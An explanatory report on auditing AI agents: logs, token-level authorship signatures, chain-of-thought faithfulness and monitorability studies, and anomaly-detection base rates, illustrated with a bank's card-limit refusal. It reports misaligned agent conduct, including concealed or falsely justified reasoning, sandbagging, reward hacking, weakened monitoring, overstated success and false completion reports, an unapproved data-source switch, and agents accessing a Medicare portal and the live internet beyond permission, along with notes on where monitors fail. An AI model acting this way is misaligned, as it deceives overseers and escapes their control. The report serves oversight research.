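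*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends keeping an agent's inputs, each step it took and its final outputs, and recording whether the benchmark, the surrounding software or the model produced each item. A reader can then check which of them was at fault. Canale and Soulis had to make a similar distinction in their simulated shop. They set aside 31 runs that had reached the step limit, but counted 26 of these as successes in the agents' success rate because they had already completed the task.

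### Recovering authorship without a log

Sometimes the log is gone and only a text remains, such as a report copied into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signature in the words each agent writes. Each agent has its own secret key. Before the model chooses a token, software slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding words. A reader does not notice the difference, and the researchers found no significant loss of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

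An auditor who has all the keys can later calculate how well each token fits each agent's pattern. Single tokens say little, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × (x<sub>t</sub>(a) + x<sub>t+1</sub>(a) + … + x<sub>t+w−1</sub>(a)).

Here x<sub>t</sub>(a) is the score of token t for agent a. The agent with the highest average score over a passage probably wrote it, and a lasting change in which agent scores highest suggests that another agent took over.

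In the main tests, with four to six agents in different arrangements, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. Language models guessing from the text alone got at most 32.1% right. In a harder test on failed runs from Who&When, the researchers removed all agent names, restored them as well as they could from the signatures, and asked which agent had caused the failure. The answer was correct in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% without signatures and 33% to 54% with the original names.

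The method cannot replace a log, because its signatures identify who wrote a text, not what the agents did. In the card-limit case, they might confirm that the first agent wrote the refusal email, but they could not reveal the failed query to source 1, the switch to source 2 or the missing approval, because none of these left any words in the email. Someone also has to install the method before the agents write anything, every agent has to take part, and whoever runs the model must be able to alter its token probabilities. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signatures, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could remove or forge them.

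Later methods put the signature in an agent's actions instead, for example by influencing which of several equivalent tools it chooses. *TRACE* (2026) notes that at many steps only one tool makes sense, and steering the agent towards another would spoil the task. An auditor also needs a record of the actions to find the signature, so these methods can help identify the agent behind a log but can't replace a missing log.

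## Whether a log can show why an agent acted

Finding the step that changed an outcome does not explain why the agent took it. The customer whose bank refused to raise their card limit wants to know the reason, but "reason" can mean at least four different things. A log can record some of these fully and one only as text that may be inaccurate, but it cannot record another in any usable form.

### Four things people call a reason

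| Meaning of "reason" | In the card-limit refusal | Can a log hold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs available | Customer file, credit score, "not affordable" | Yes, if the bank records the content |
| Rule or permission | The card-limit policy | Yes, if the bank adds a field for it |
| Written reasoning | "Her income is too low for a €5,000 limit" | Yes, if the model's provider returns the text |
| Computation | The arithmetic that turned the context into a refusal | Not in a form that people can read as a reason |

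Logged inputs show only what the agent could have used. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a test of ten combinations of models and harnesses, found that agents may carry on even when researchers withhold the decisive evidence. If an agent would have acted without a piece of evidence, finding that evidence in the log does not explain the action. A permission does not explain it either, because the same permission can allow different actions. The card-limit policy, for example, allowed the agent to refuse or approve.

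Written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. It looks like an explanation, and *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. This is justified only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it includes the considerations that actually produced the output.

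The model's computation produced the output, but it consists of a vast number of arithmetic operations. Someone with a copy of the model could store the intermediate values, but the resulting file of numbers would not by itself explain the action. The survey *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes interpretability, which concerns these internal mechanisms and mainly serves developers and auditors, from explainability, which concerns justifications that make sense to the people affected.

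### Planting a hint

Because nobody can simply compare the written reasoning with the computation, researchers change something they control and look for it in the text:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
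4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is

switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers.

If a hint changes 40 answers and appears in the reasoning for 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, the answer hidden in a question's metadata and an answer key obtained without permission. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a later study with the same design, reports that in Anthropic's study Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Anthropic also found that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long log entry is not necessarily complete. Training that rewarded correct answers raised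 the rates only modestly before the gains levelled off.

In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. Young reports that the models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers, according to the Exame news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). An investigator might notice a missing explanation but accept a plausible false one and stop investigating.

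The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it with different reasoning each time. For instance, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and also answer yes to the reverse question. Models trained to reason at length did this less often, but still did it sometimes.

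### Newer models and information from tools

Young gave 498 questions with hints to 12 models whose weights are publicly available. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not strongly related to model size. The reasoning acknowledged a hint about unauthorised access to the answers 79.4% of the time, but a claim that the model had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

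These figures do not show that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the difference came from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an update to the model by its provider. Classifying the same texts differently raised the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. A bank that reads such a percentage in a supplier's brochure would need to know how the supplier measured it.

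Questions with hints in the prompt are also unlike the work of an agent, which gets much of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this difference on 15 models with public weights. In one task, a model answered a question about a county's vote on resettling refugees. The researchers included information about the user's political views, using identical text in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. They checked whether the answer followed the user's views and whether the reasoning recorded a decision to adapt to them.

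Their main measure is the share of all cases in which the answer follows the preference without such a record:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision).

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of those have a recorded decision, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow it without a recorded decision.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a user message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Unrecorded adoption was 3 to 21 points higher with tools. Models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when they received a summary. Telling the models to name the source of everything they used narrowed the difference between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it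 for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the reasoning about user messages became less complete.

This matters for the bank because its agent receives the file, the score and the affordability result from tools or another agent. But the experiment was about personal preferences, and the researchers wrote the single tool call in advance instead of letting the model choose it. The experiment therefore does not establish that an agent would leave an income figure out of its reasoning in the same way.

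*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents generally carry out the decision they state, but often fail to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. This suggests that an investigator should check whether the logged reasoning supports the stated decision. An entry may end in "refuse" and be followed by a refusal even though the reasoning before it doesn't support refusing. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) measured whether a model's final answer depended on an intermediate result, and found that the gap between the two nearly disappeared across eight models when the result went through a tool call. This is a reason for the bank to have the agent pass its figures to a calculation tool. The log would then contain the numbers the tool used, as well as the model's text about them.

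### When the provider returns only a summary

The tests described so far need the full reasoning, which the bank may never receive. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) omits Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series from a comparison because their providers shared only summarised reasoning. Codex also returns only a summary in readable form.

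A consideration may be missing from a summary because the model left it out of its reasoning or because the summary left out that part of the reasoning. The rates reported by Young and by Gema and colleagues come from models whose original reasoning text the researchers could read, so those rates do not apply to summaries.

The agent's final message is a poor substitute for its reasoning text. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If the bank's agent behaved like this, a log of only its final messages could omit the main consideration even though the model had written it in its reasoning. The bank could instead use a model with public weights and store the full reasoning text.

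### What written reasoning can still reveal

Reasoning that omits a hint can still be useful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning, because any short text about a vast computation has to leave something out. When they replaced reasoning that had failed the hint test with an ellipsis, the model's answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning had affected those answers without mentioning the hint.

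They also had models answer the same question repeatedly. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor hint was close to 90% for one small model, but below 50% for two others. This supports the view that some omissions are a matter of selection. The result is less helpful to an investigator, because the log contains only one run. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts would mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup>), but the single run in the log would still omit it 87% of the time.

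Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot do the task without it. The evaluation group METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. The group chose mathematics questions that a model had failed in ten out of ten attempts, then supplied a clue to the answer, so a correct answer indicated that the model had used the clue. Some clues were plain, and others took several steps to decipher.

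In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decipher without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of deciphering it. Another model, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not. It did almost as well with the simplest clues, even though the reasoning often did not mention them. METR had to use an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often than normal.

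The card-limit refusal is probably an easy task by this standard. A model that receives the words "not affordable" can refuse without working anything out in writing, so its written reasoning is less certain to include what determined its action than the written reasoning for a long calculation.

OpenAI's researchers study monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour from what it observes. This is a more practical question than whether reasoning is faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The reasoning is incomplete, but anyone who knows that fact can follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, takes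 a similar approach. It measures whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the same output. Several leading models did well on difficult benchmarks, but reasoning can pass this test and still differ from what the model relied on.

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it recognises by the share of negative cases it clears, so guessing scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Across 24 test environments, monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the actions and answers. Monitors that saw all three generally did best, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The monitors had weaknesses, including one that resembles the card-limit case. When tools failed, some agents falsely reported that they had completed the task, and their reasoning gave no sign of it.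 The researchers suggest that such a false report is too simple to require written reasoning.

More recent models have weakened the case for relying on the chain of thought. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that auditors need methods beyond examining the chain of thought.

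OpenAI's latest follow-up, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), offers an explanation. It measures how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text reason better without writing, and some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. If they are right, METR's reassuring result will apply to fewer tasks over time, because models will be able to do more tasks without writing.

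The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model's reasoning for being informative about its output. This improved monitoring of three models whose reasoning other training had made less informative, and also of models that had not had that other training.

Reading an agent's reasoning can also mislead an auditor. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. This is a single result, and OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation. In their own test, Gema and colleagues found that reasoning helped a capable monitor slightly in detecting that an answer followed a preference in the user's message, but made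 no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. An auditor would do well to judge the recorded actions before reading the agent's reasons.

### Reasons written before and after the act

The reasoning a model writes before it acts becomes part of its context and can influence the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) demonstrated this with agents moving through simple grid worlds. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the reasoning from a different decision and forced the agent to choose, its choice followed the inserted text. This does not show that every sentence of the reasoning affects the action.

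An explanation written after an action cannot have influenced it. In the card-limit run, the agent saved the refusal at 10:02:46 and sent the email at 10:02:48. If it composed the email in between, any reason in the email was written after the decision. That reason may be correct, but it needs support from the earlier log entries.

Questioning a model afterwards can still produce evidence of why it acted. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers kept the original prompt, reasoning and answer in the model's context and asked follow-up questions, such as whether it had made meaningful use of a hint. The model's reasoning about these questions made monitoring more accurate, especially when it had reasoned only briefly the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor had the model's follow-up answers but not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI describes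 these results as preliminary.

To do this months later, the bank would need the same model and the full original context. If it gives its current model the log and asks why the agent refused, the reply is only that model's interpretation of the log. For each explanation, the bank should therefore record which model version wrote it, when, and what that version had in its context.

### Inputs, authority and outcome

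For accountability, an auditor arguably needs to know only what information the agent had, who or what authorised it to act, and what it did, not why it did it. People outside the organisation can check much of this against other records, but nobody can check a model's account of its reasons in the same way. A loan officer's stated reasons may also be a rationalisation, and the bank is answerable for the decision either way.

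The "Minimal Explanation Packet" that Raza and colleagues propose for audits comes close to this view. It combines a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of its tools, hashes of the evidence, and information about policies and fairness. Raza and colleagues do not claim that the packet makes explanations unnecessary.

In the card-limit refusal, the bank can use such a record to identify and address errors without knowing what went on inside the model. The inputs show that the second agent used an income of €1,900 from source 2. If the customer proves that she earns €2,900, the bank can correct the figure and repeat the assessment. The missing approval shows that the agent had no authority to switch sources, and the bank can take responsibility for that breach.

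If a fixed rule determines the outcome, the record also supplies a complete reason. Suppose the bank's rule is that the monthly payment on a fully used card, set at 5% of the limit, may not exceed 12% of income. For a limit of €5,000, the payment is €250. The most she may pay is

0.12 × €1,900 = €228 with the recorded income, and

0.12 × €2,900 = €348 with the income she claims.

The first figure requires a refusal and the second allows the increase. If an ordinary program applies the rule, anyone can repeat the calculation, and the agent's written reasoning adds nothing.

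The argument fails when the agent has discretion. Suppose the policy requires it to consider the customer's overall circumstances, and her file includes her income, credit score and postcode. One agent might refuse because of her income and another because of her postcode, but the log would record the same inputs, authority and outcome for both. The customer would have good reason to care which reason the agent used, whatever explanation the law entitles her to.

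If the agent's written reasoning mentioned the postcode, the bank would have a strong reason to investigate, but the lack of a mention would not show that the postcode had no effect. Replaying the request with a different postcode, or comparing decisions about many similar customers, would give better evidence. The bank could also limit the agent to collecting the figures and leave the decision to a program with a published rule, but it would lose the flexibility that may have been its reason for using an agent.

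## How anomaly detection selects runs for review

Replaying a run or testing the reasons behind it takes so much work that an investigator can do it for only a few runs. Complaints are one way to choose them, but the customer in the card-limit case could not see that the second agent had switched data sources, so she could not complain about it. Anomaly detection can reduce the bank's 2,000 runs a day to a number that people can read. But when harmful runs are rare, almost all the runs it selects are harmless. And because it selects unusual runs, it can miss a wrong that an agent commits every day.

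### From a trace to an alert

The process has five steps:

1. Software turns each run into features, which are measurable properties such as the tools the agent called, their order, the volume of data and the places it sent data to.
2. Staff write down the expected pattern, or a program learns it from past runs.
3. The program scores each new run by how far it departs from the pattern.
4. A run that scores above a set threshold triggers an alert.
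5. A reviewer opens the trace and decides whether anything was wrong.

The features of the card-limit run might look like this, with invented usual values:

| Feature | Usual run | Card-limit run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 6 | 7 |
| Order | One income query, then a decision | Two income queries, then a decision |
| Duration | 20 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Customer data read | 40 kilobytes | 38 kilobytes |
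| Outside destinations | Credit service, income source 1, customer | The same, and income source 2 |

A detector that measured only data volume, which is a sensible way to find data theft, would flag nothing here. The choice of features therefore limits what the bank can find.

The threshold determines how many traces people have to read. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring groups of agents, leaves the choice to the user, because a lower threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more harmless runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend starting from the number of alerts that staff can handle. If the bank's staff can read 20 traces a day, the bank can set the threshold at the score that 1% of past runs exceeded. This doesn't require examples of harmful runs, but the bank won't learn how many harmful runs score below the threshold.

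### Fixed rules and sequence models

The simplest way to define the expected pattern is with a list of fixed rules, such as "flag any run that queries more than one income source". Staff can explain an alert from such a rule in a sentence. But a rule covers only what its author thought of, and a broad rule flags a lot of harmless behaviour.

A sequence model instead estimates how likely each step is, given the steps before it. The most basic version considers only the previous step and counts what followed it in past runs. An unlikely step gets a high surprise value, −log<sub>2</sub>(p), where p is its probability. Suppose the bank's past runs gave these figures:

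| From | To | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer file | Credit score | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Credit score | Income source 1 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Income source 1 | Decision | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Income source 1 | Income source 2 | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| Income source 2 | Decision | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Decision | Email | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The average surprise of a run is then

(0.07 + 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.01) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.04 for an ordinary run, and

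(0.07 + 0.03 + 6.64 + 0.07 + 0.01) ÷ 5 ≈ 1.4 for the card-limit run.

With a threshold of 1, the bank would review the card-limit run and could discover that nobody had approved the switch. Averaging prevents long runs from looking unusual just because they have more steps, but it also makes a single unusual event harder to detect. In a run of 40 steps, the same switch would add only 0.17 to the average. The bank could use the highest surprise in the run instead, but this would produce more alerts. More complex sequence models use neural networks that also take earlier steps into account.

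### Learned baselines and language models as judges

A learned baseline summarises many features of past runs. If the usual duration is 20 seconds with a standard deviation of 7, the card-limit run, at 48 seconds, is (48 − 20) ÷ 7 = 4 standard deviations longer than usual. The program combines the distances for all the features into one score. Naagarajan and Streif's baseline needs only runs that the operator trusts, not examples of failures.

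Other baselines have more structure. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the stable units of work that make up an agent's runs and checks whether each unit in a new trace meets certain conditions. On its own benchmark, which includes an agent that assesses patients for a clinic, it outperformed five general language models overall. A later paper, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), notes that this method needs labelled templates for each scenario. A bank that often gives its agents new tasks would have to keep preparing new templates.

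A language model can also act as a judge that receives the trace and a description of misconduct, then returns a verdict. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that game their evaluations, instructs the judge to reason carefully and then estimate, from 0 to 100, the probability that the user would want the transcript flagged. The judge does not need to compare the run with past runs, so in principle it can recognise misconduct even when it is common. This is not strictly anomaly detection, but it also selects which runs people review.

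Language-model judges are expensive when logs are long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. METR spent roughly $400,000 having language models analyse the evidence. It warned that the models were often unreliable, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

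### Detection rates on agent traces

The detection rate is the share of harmful runs that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Judging a detector requires both rates, because one that flags every run has a detection rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go beyond their instructions, compared fixed rules with a language-model judge on the same runs. Hall and Thompson tested five language models as judges on MALT, a dataset that METR (2025) built from transcripts of agents doing its evaluation tasks. Human reviewers had labelled the transcripts for reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms.

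| Test | Detector | Target | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StepShield* | Fixed rules | Rogue behaviour | 86% | 78% |
| *StepShield* | Language-model judge | Rogue behaviour | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| Naagarajan and Streif | Learned baseline | Failed customer-service runs | 63.2% | 10% |
| Hall and Thompson | Best language-model judges | Reward hacking | Nearly all | 5% |
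| Hall and Thompson | Best language-model judges | Sandbagging | About 80% | 5% |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. In the two from *StepShield*, the judge far outperformed the fixed rules, which flagged harmless runs almost as often as harmful ones. Well-chosen rules for one narrow task would probably do better, but *StepShield* also cites false positive rates of 30% to 60% for other pattern-matching detectors.

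The sandbagging results may be less relevant to real agents, because researchers typically produced the transcripts by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instruction from its reasoning. Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, also refused to review the logs with the prompt Hall and Thompson used.

Training a detector on artificial data carries similar risks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* mentions an earlier detector, developed on 35,000 synthetic traces, that flagged 66.7% of harmless data. *TrajAD* (2026) altered correct runs to create faulty ones and trained a small language model on both. This model detected the faults and found the faulty step better than general-purpose models did. As with failure attribution, results like this need to be confirmed on natural failures.

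It also matters whether a rate applies to steps or to runs. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on tool calls that leak information. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls, at least one flag appeared in 59% of the episodes, and 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. If flags had been independent of one another, about 69% of episodes would have had one. For the bank's runs of 40 steps, independent flags at 5% per step would affect

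1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup> ≈ 87% of harmless runs.

When a supplier quotes a false positive rate of 1%, that may be the rate per step, in which case the detector would flag about 33% of the bank's customers.

### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of all runs that are harmful. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 runs are harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will produce

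10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alerts, and

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alerts.

Fewer than one alert in 1,000 is true, even though the detector classifies about 99% of runs correctly. With a base rate b, a detection rate r and a false positive rate f, the precision, or share of alerts that are true, is

rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b)).

For half the alerts to be true, there can be only 9.5 false ones. The false positive rate would have to be 9.5 ÷ 999,990, or about 1 in 105,000. Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because catching every harmful run would add only half a true alert.

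It is also hard to show that a detector is this good. If it flags none of n harmless test runs, one can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. Establishing a rate of 1 in 105,000 would take about 315,000 harmless runs with no false alerts, more than five months of the bank's traffic. If a detector raised no false alerts in 1,000 harmless runs, its false positive rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alerts per million harmless runs.

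The bank's main difficulty would be keeping reviewers attentive. At 2,000 requests a day, a million runs take 500 days, so there would be about 20 false alerts a day. One reviewer could check them in 3 hours 20 minutes, at ten minutes each. But a true alert would arrive only about once every 53 days, after more than 1,000 false ones. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, testers became much worse at refusing dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. Alert reviewers may do better because they have more time for each case, but they would have to work for weeks without finding anything.

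Test results often hide this problem because harmful runs are common in test data. In one set of runs that Naagarajan and Streif used, 87% were failures, and precision was 97% to 99%. They calculate that the learned baseline in the table would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. *StepShield* reports a precision of 60% for its judge at a base rate of 8.1%, which it calls realistic. If 10 runs in a million were harmful, the same judge would produce about 5,900 false alerts for each true one.

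A high ROC-AUC can be misleading for the same reason. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of agents that an attacker had taken over. One detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.879, but with its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it gave 12.2 false alerts for each true one when 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.1% of runs were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless run. At a base rate of 2%, it was 11.7% against ordinary harmless runs but 3.9% against runs chosen because they were hard to distinguish from attacks.

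### Alerts in deployed systems

Computer security teams have long faced the base-rate problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, credits Axelsson with describing it formally about two decades ago. The survey also cites measurements from one large security centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts (one in 10,000) were linked to real attacks. This is about a tenth of the precision in the worked example. The centre monitored computer systems in general, not agents, but its figures suggest that the example is not unduly pessimistic. The survey proposes measuring the share of alerts on which nobody reaches any decision, which would be a useful figure for a bank to track.

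Some kinds of misconduct by agents are much more common than attacks. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used language-model judges to assess about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained severe cases of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% contained severe overstatements of its success. In sessions from Zhang's own organisation, Transluce, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. At a base rate of 1.9%, the detector in the worked example would have a precision of about 65%. The base-rate problem is much worse for detecting rare data thefts than for detecting exaggerated results.

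Those rates depend on the judges' false positives. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of sessions, more than half of the 1.9% could be false positives. That seems unlikely, because the judge for weakened monitoring flagged almost nothing severe in 3,671 Transluce sessions, and Zhang had refined the instructions to avoid false positives in severe cases. But sessions in the public collection may be harder to judge.

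Operators can reduce false alerts by checking runs in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a system for the company's own agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, probes first screen the model's internal activity and are set to catch as much as possible, even if they raise false alarms. A language model reviews what they flag, and an investigating agent examines what still looks suspicious. Training runs of the most advanced models and internal use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the language model. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* explains that, for sensitive work, software also compares the transcript with network records before sending any alert to a person.

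Suppose the probes catch 99% of harmful runs and flag 5% of harmless ones, and the language model has the same detection and false positive rates as in the earlier example. Of a million runs with 10 harmful ones, about 50,000 harmless runs reach the language model, which flags 500 of them along with 9.4 harmful ones. One alert in 54 is then true, instead of one in about 1,050. This assumes the two stages make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because a strange but harmless run may look suspicious to both. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes a similar limit in surveillance systems. Requiring more matching signs before flagging someone quickly reduces false positives, but beyond a certain point the system also misses more of its real targets.

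OpenAI also sends the next stage a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. A random sample is unlikely to catch any particular harmful run, but it shows what kinds of behaviour the probes miss. The bank could likewise use a few of its 20 daily reviews to check a random sample of unflagged runs.

Detectors that produce too many false alarms for individual cases can still be useful for statistics. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts the problem at 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. If a detector flags a share q of all runs, its error rates give an estimate of the base rate:

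b = (q − f) ÷ (r − f).

If a detector has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, a bank that sees 6.5% of its runs flagged can estimate that 2% of all runs are harmful. The estimate is sensitive to errors in those rates. If the false positive rate were 5.5%, the estimate would be 1.3%.

### Unusual and wrong

Even a detector that measured unusualness perfectly would flag some proper runs and pass some improper ones. Suppose the bank starts to offer a card for students, and its agent now asks universities to confirm enrolment. These runs all contain a new tool and a new destination, so they all score high. Staff can approve the pattern in advance, but only if the people launching the card tell those running the detector.

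The opposite error is more serious because it produces no alert. The detector measures departures from the agent's usual behavior, so it can miss a fault that has been present from the start. Suppose the agent has refused every customer from one district since it started. In the sequence model, the probability of a refusal for these customers is 1, so the surprise is −log<sub>2</sub>(1) = 0. If the agent then treated one of these customers fairly and approved the request, that run would be the anomaly.

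To find such unfairness, the bank has to compare its decisions about similar customers in different districts. Or it can base the expected pattern on its own rules rather than on the agent's behaviour. A rule that flags any unapproved change of data source works even if the agent makes such a change every day.

Changes over time make the distinction even harder to draw. When Naagarajan and Streif changed the agent but kept the old baseline, detection got worse. It recovered after they recalculated the baseline from trusted runs of the changed agent. So the bank should update its baseline whenever a supplier releases a new model. But if it uses last week's runs without checking them, the new baseline may treat faults as normal. Suppose income source 1 breaks down for a week, and the agent switches to source 2 in half of all runs. Once the baseline includes those runs, the surprise of the switch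 falls from 6.64 to 1, and the average for the card-limit run falls from 1.4 to about 0.2. The bank would no longer review the run, although the switch is still unapproved.

Misconduct and ordinary failure both differ from a successful run, so a reviewer or judge also has to tell them apart. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested whether language models could distinguish agents that tried to cheat from agents that honestly failed, using either the final report alone or the report with a full record of actions and results. Gemini, the most capable model, did this better than the two smaller ones. When the models attempted the task themselves, Gemini succeeded in nine of ten attempts, one smaller model in two, and the other in none. This is only one task, but it suggests that a bank should choose a judge that could do the agent's job.

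### From the act to its discovery and notice

The time to discovery varied widely across incidents at OpenAI in 2026. On 18 June, one of the company's agents was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test when it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found this in August while searching for misaligned behaviour by its models, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and told the government on 10 September. The total delay was 84 days, as reported in Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Discovery took 44 to 74 days, depending on the date in August, and notifying the government took another 10 to 40. OpenAI said it spent the second period "validating and investigating the facts".

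The warning then took more time to reach the people in charge. OpenAI had sent it to a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, the agency informed the national cyber security centre on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard only the following weekend. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for investigating and disclosing such cases.

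OpenAI's review presumably relied on stored records of the June run, and it could not have found the breach if the company had deleted them after 30 days. The review established that the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Both OpenAI and the government said that there was no evidence of access to personal records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI's published account did not mention this, and investigators were still examining it in late September. The server's own records might show whether the agent wrote the files.

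Discovery was much faster when a monitor was working during the run. In September, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff could therefore investigate while the training run was still under way.

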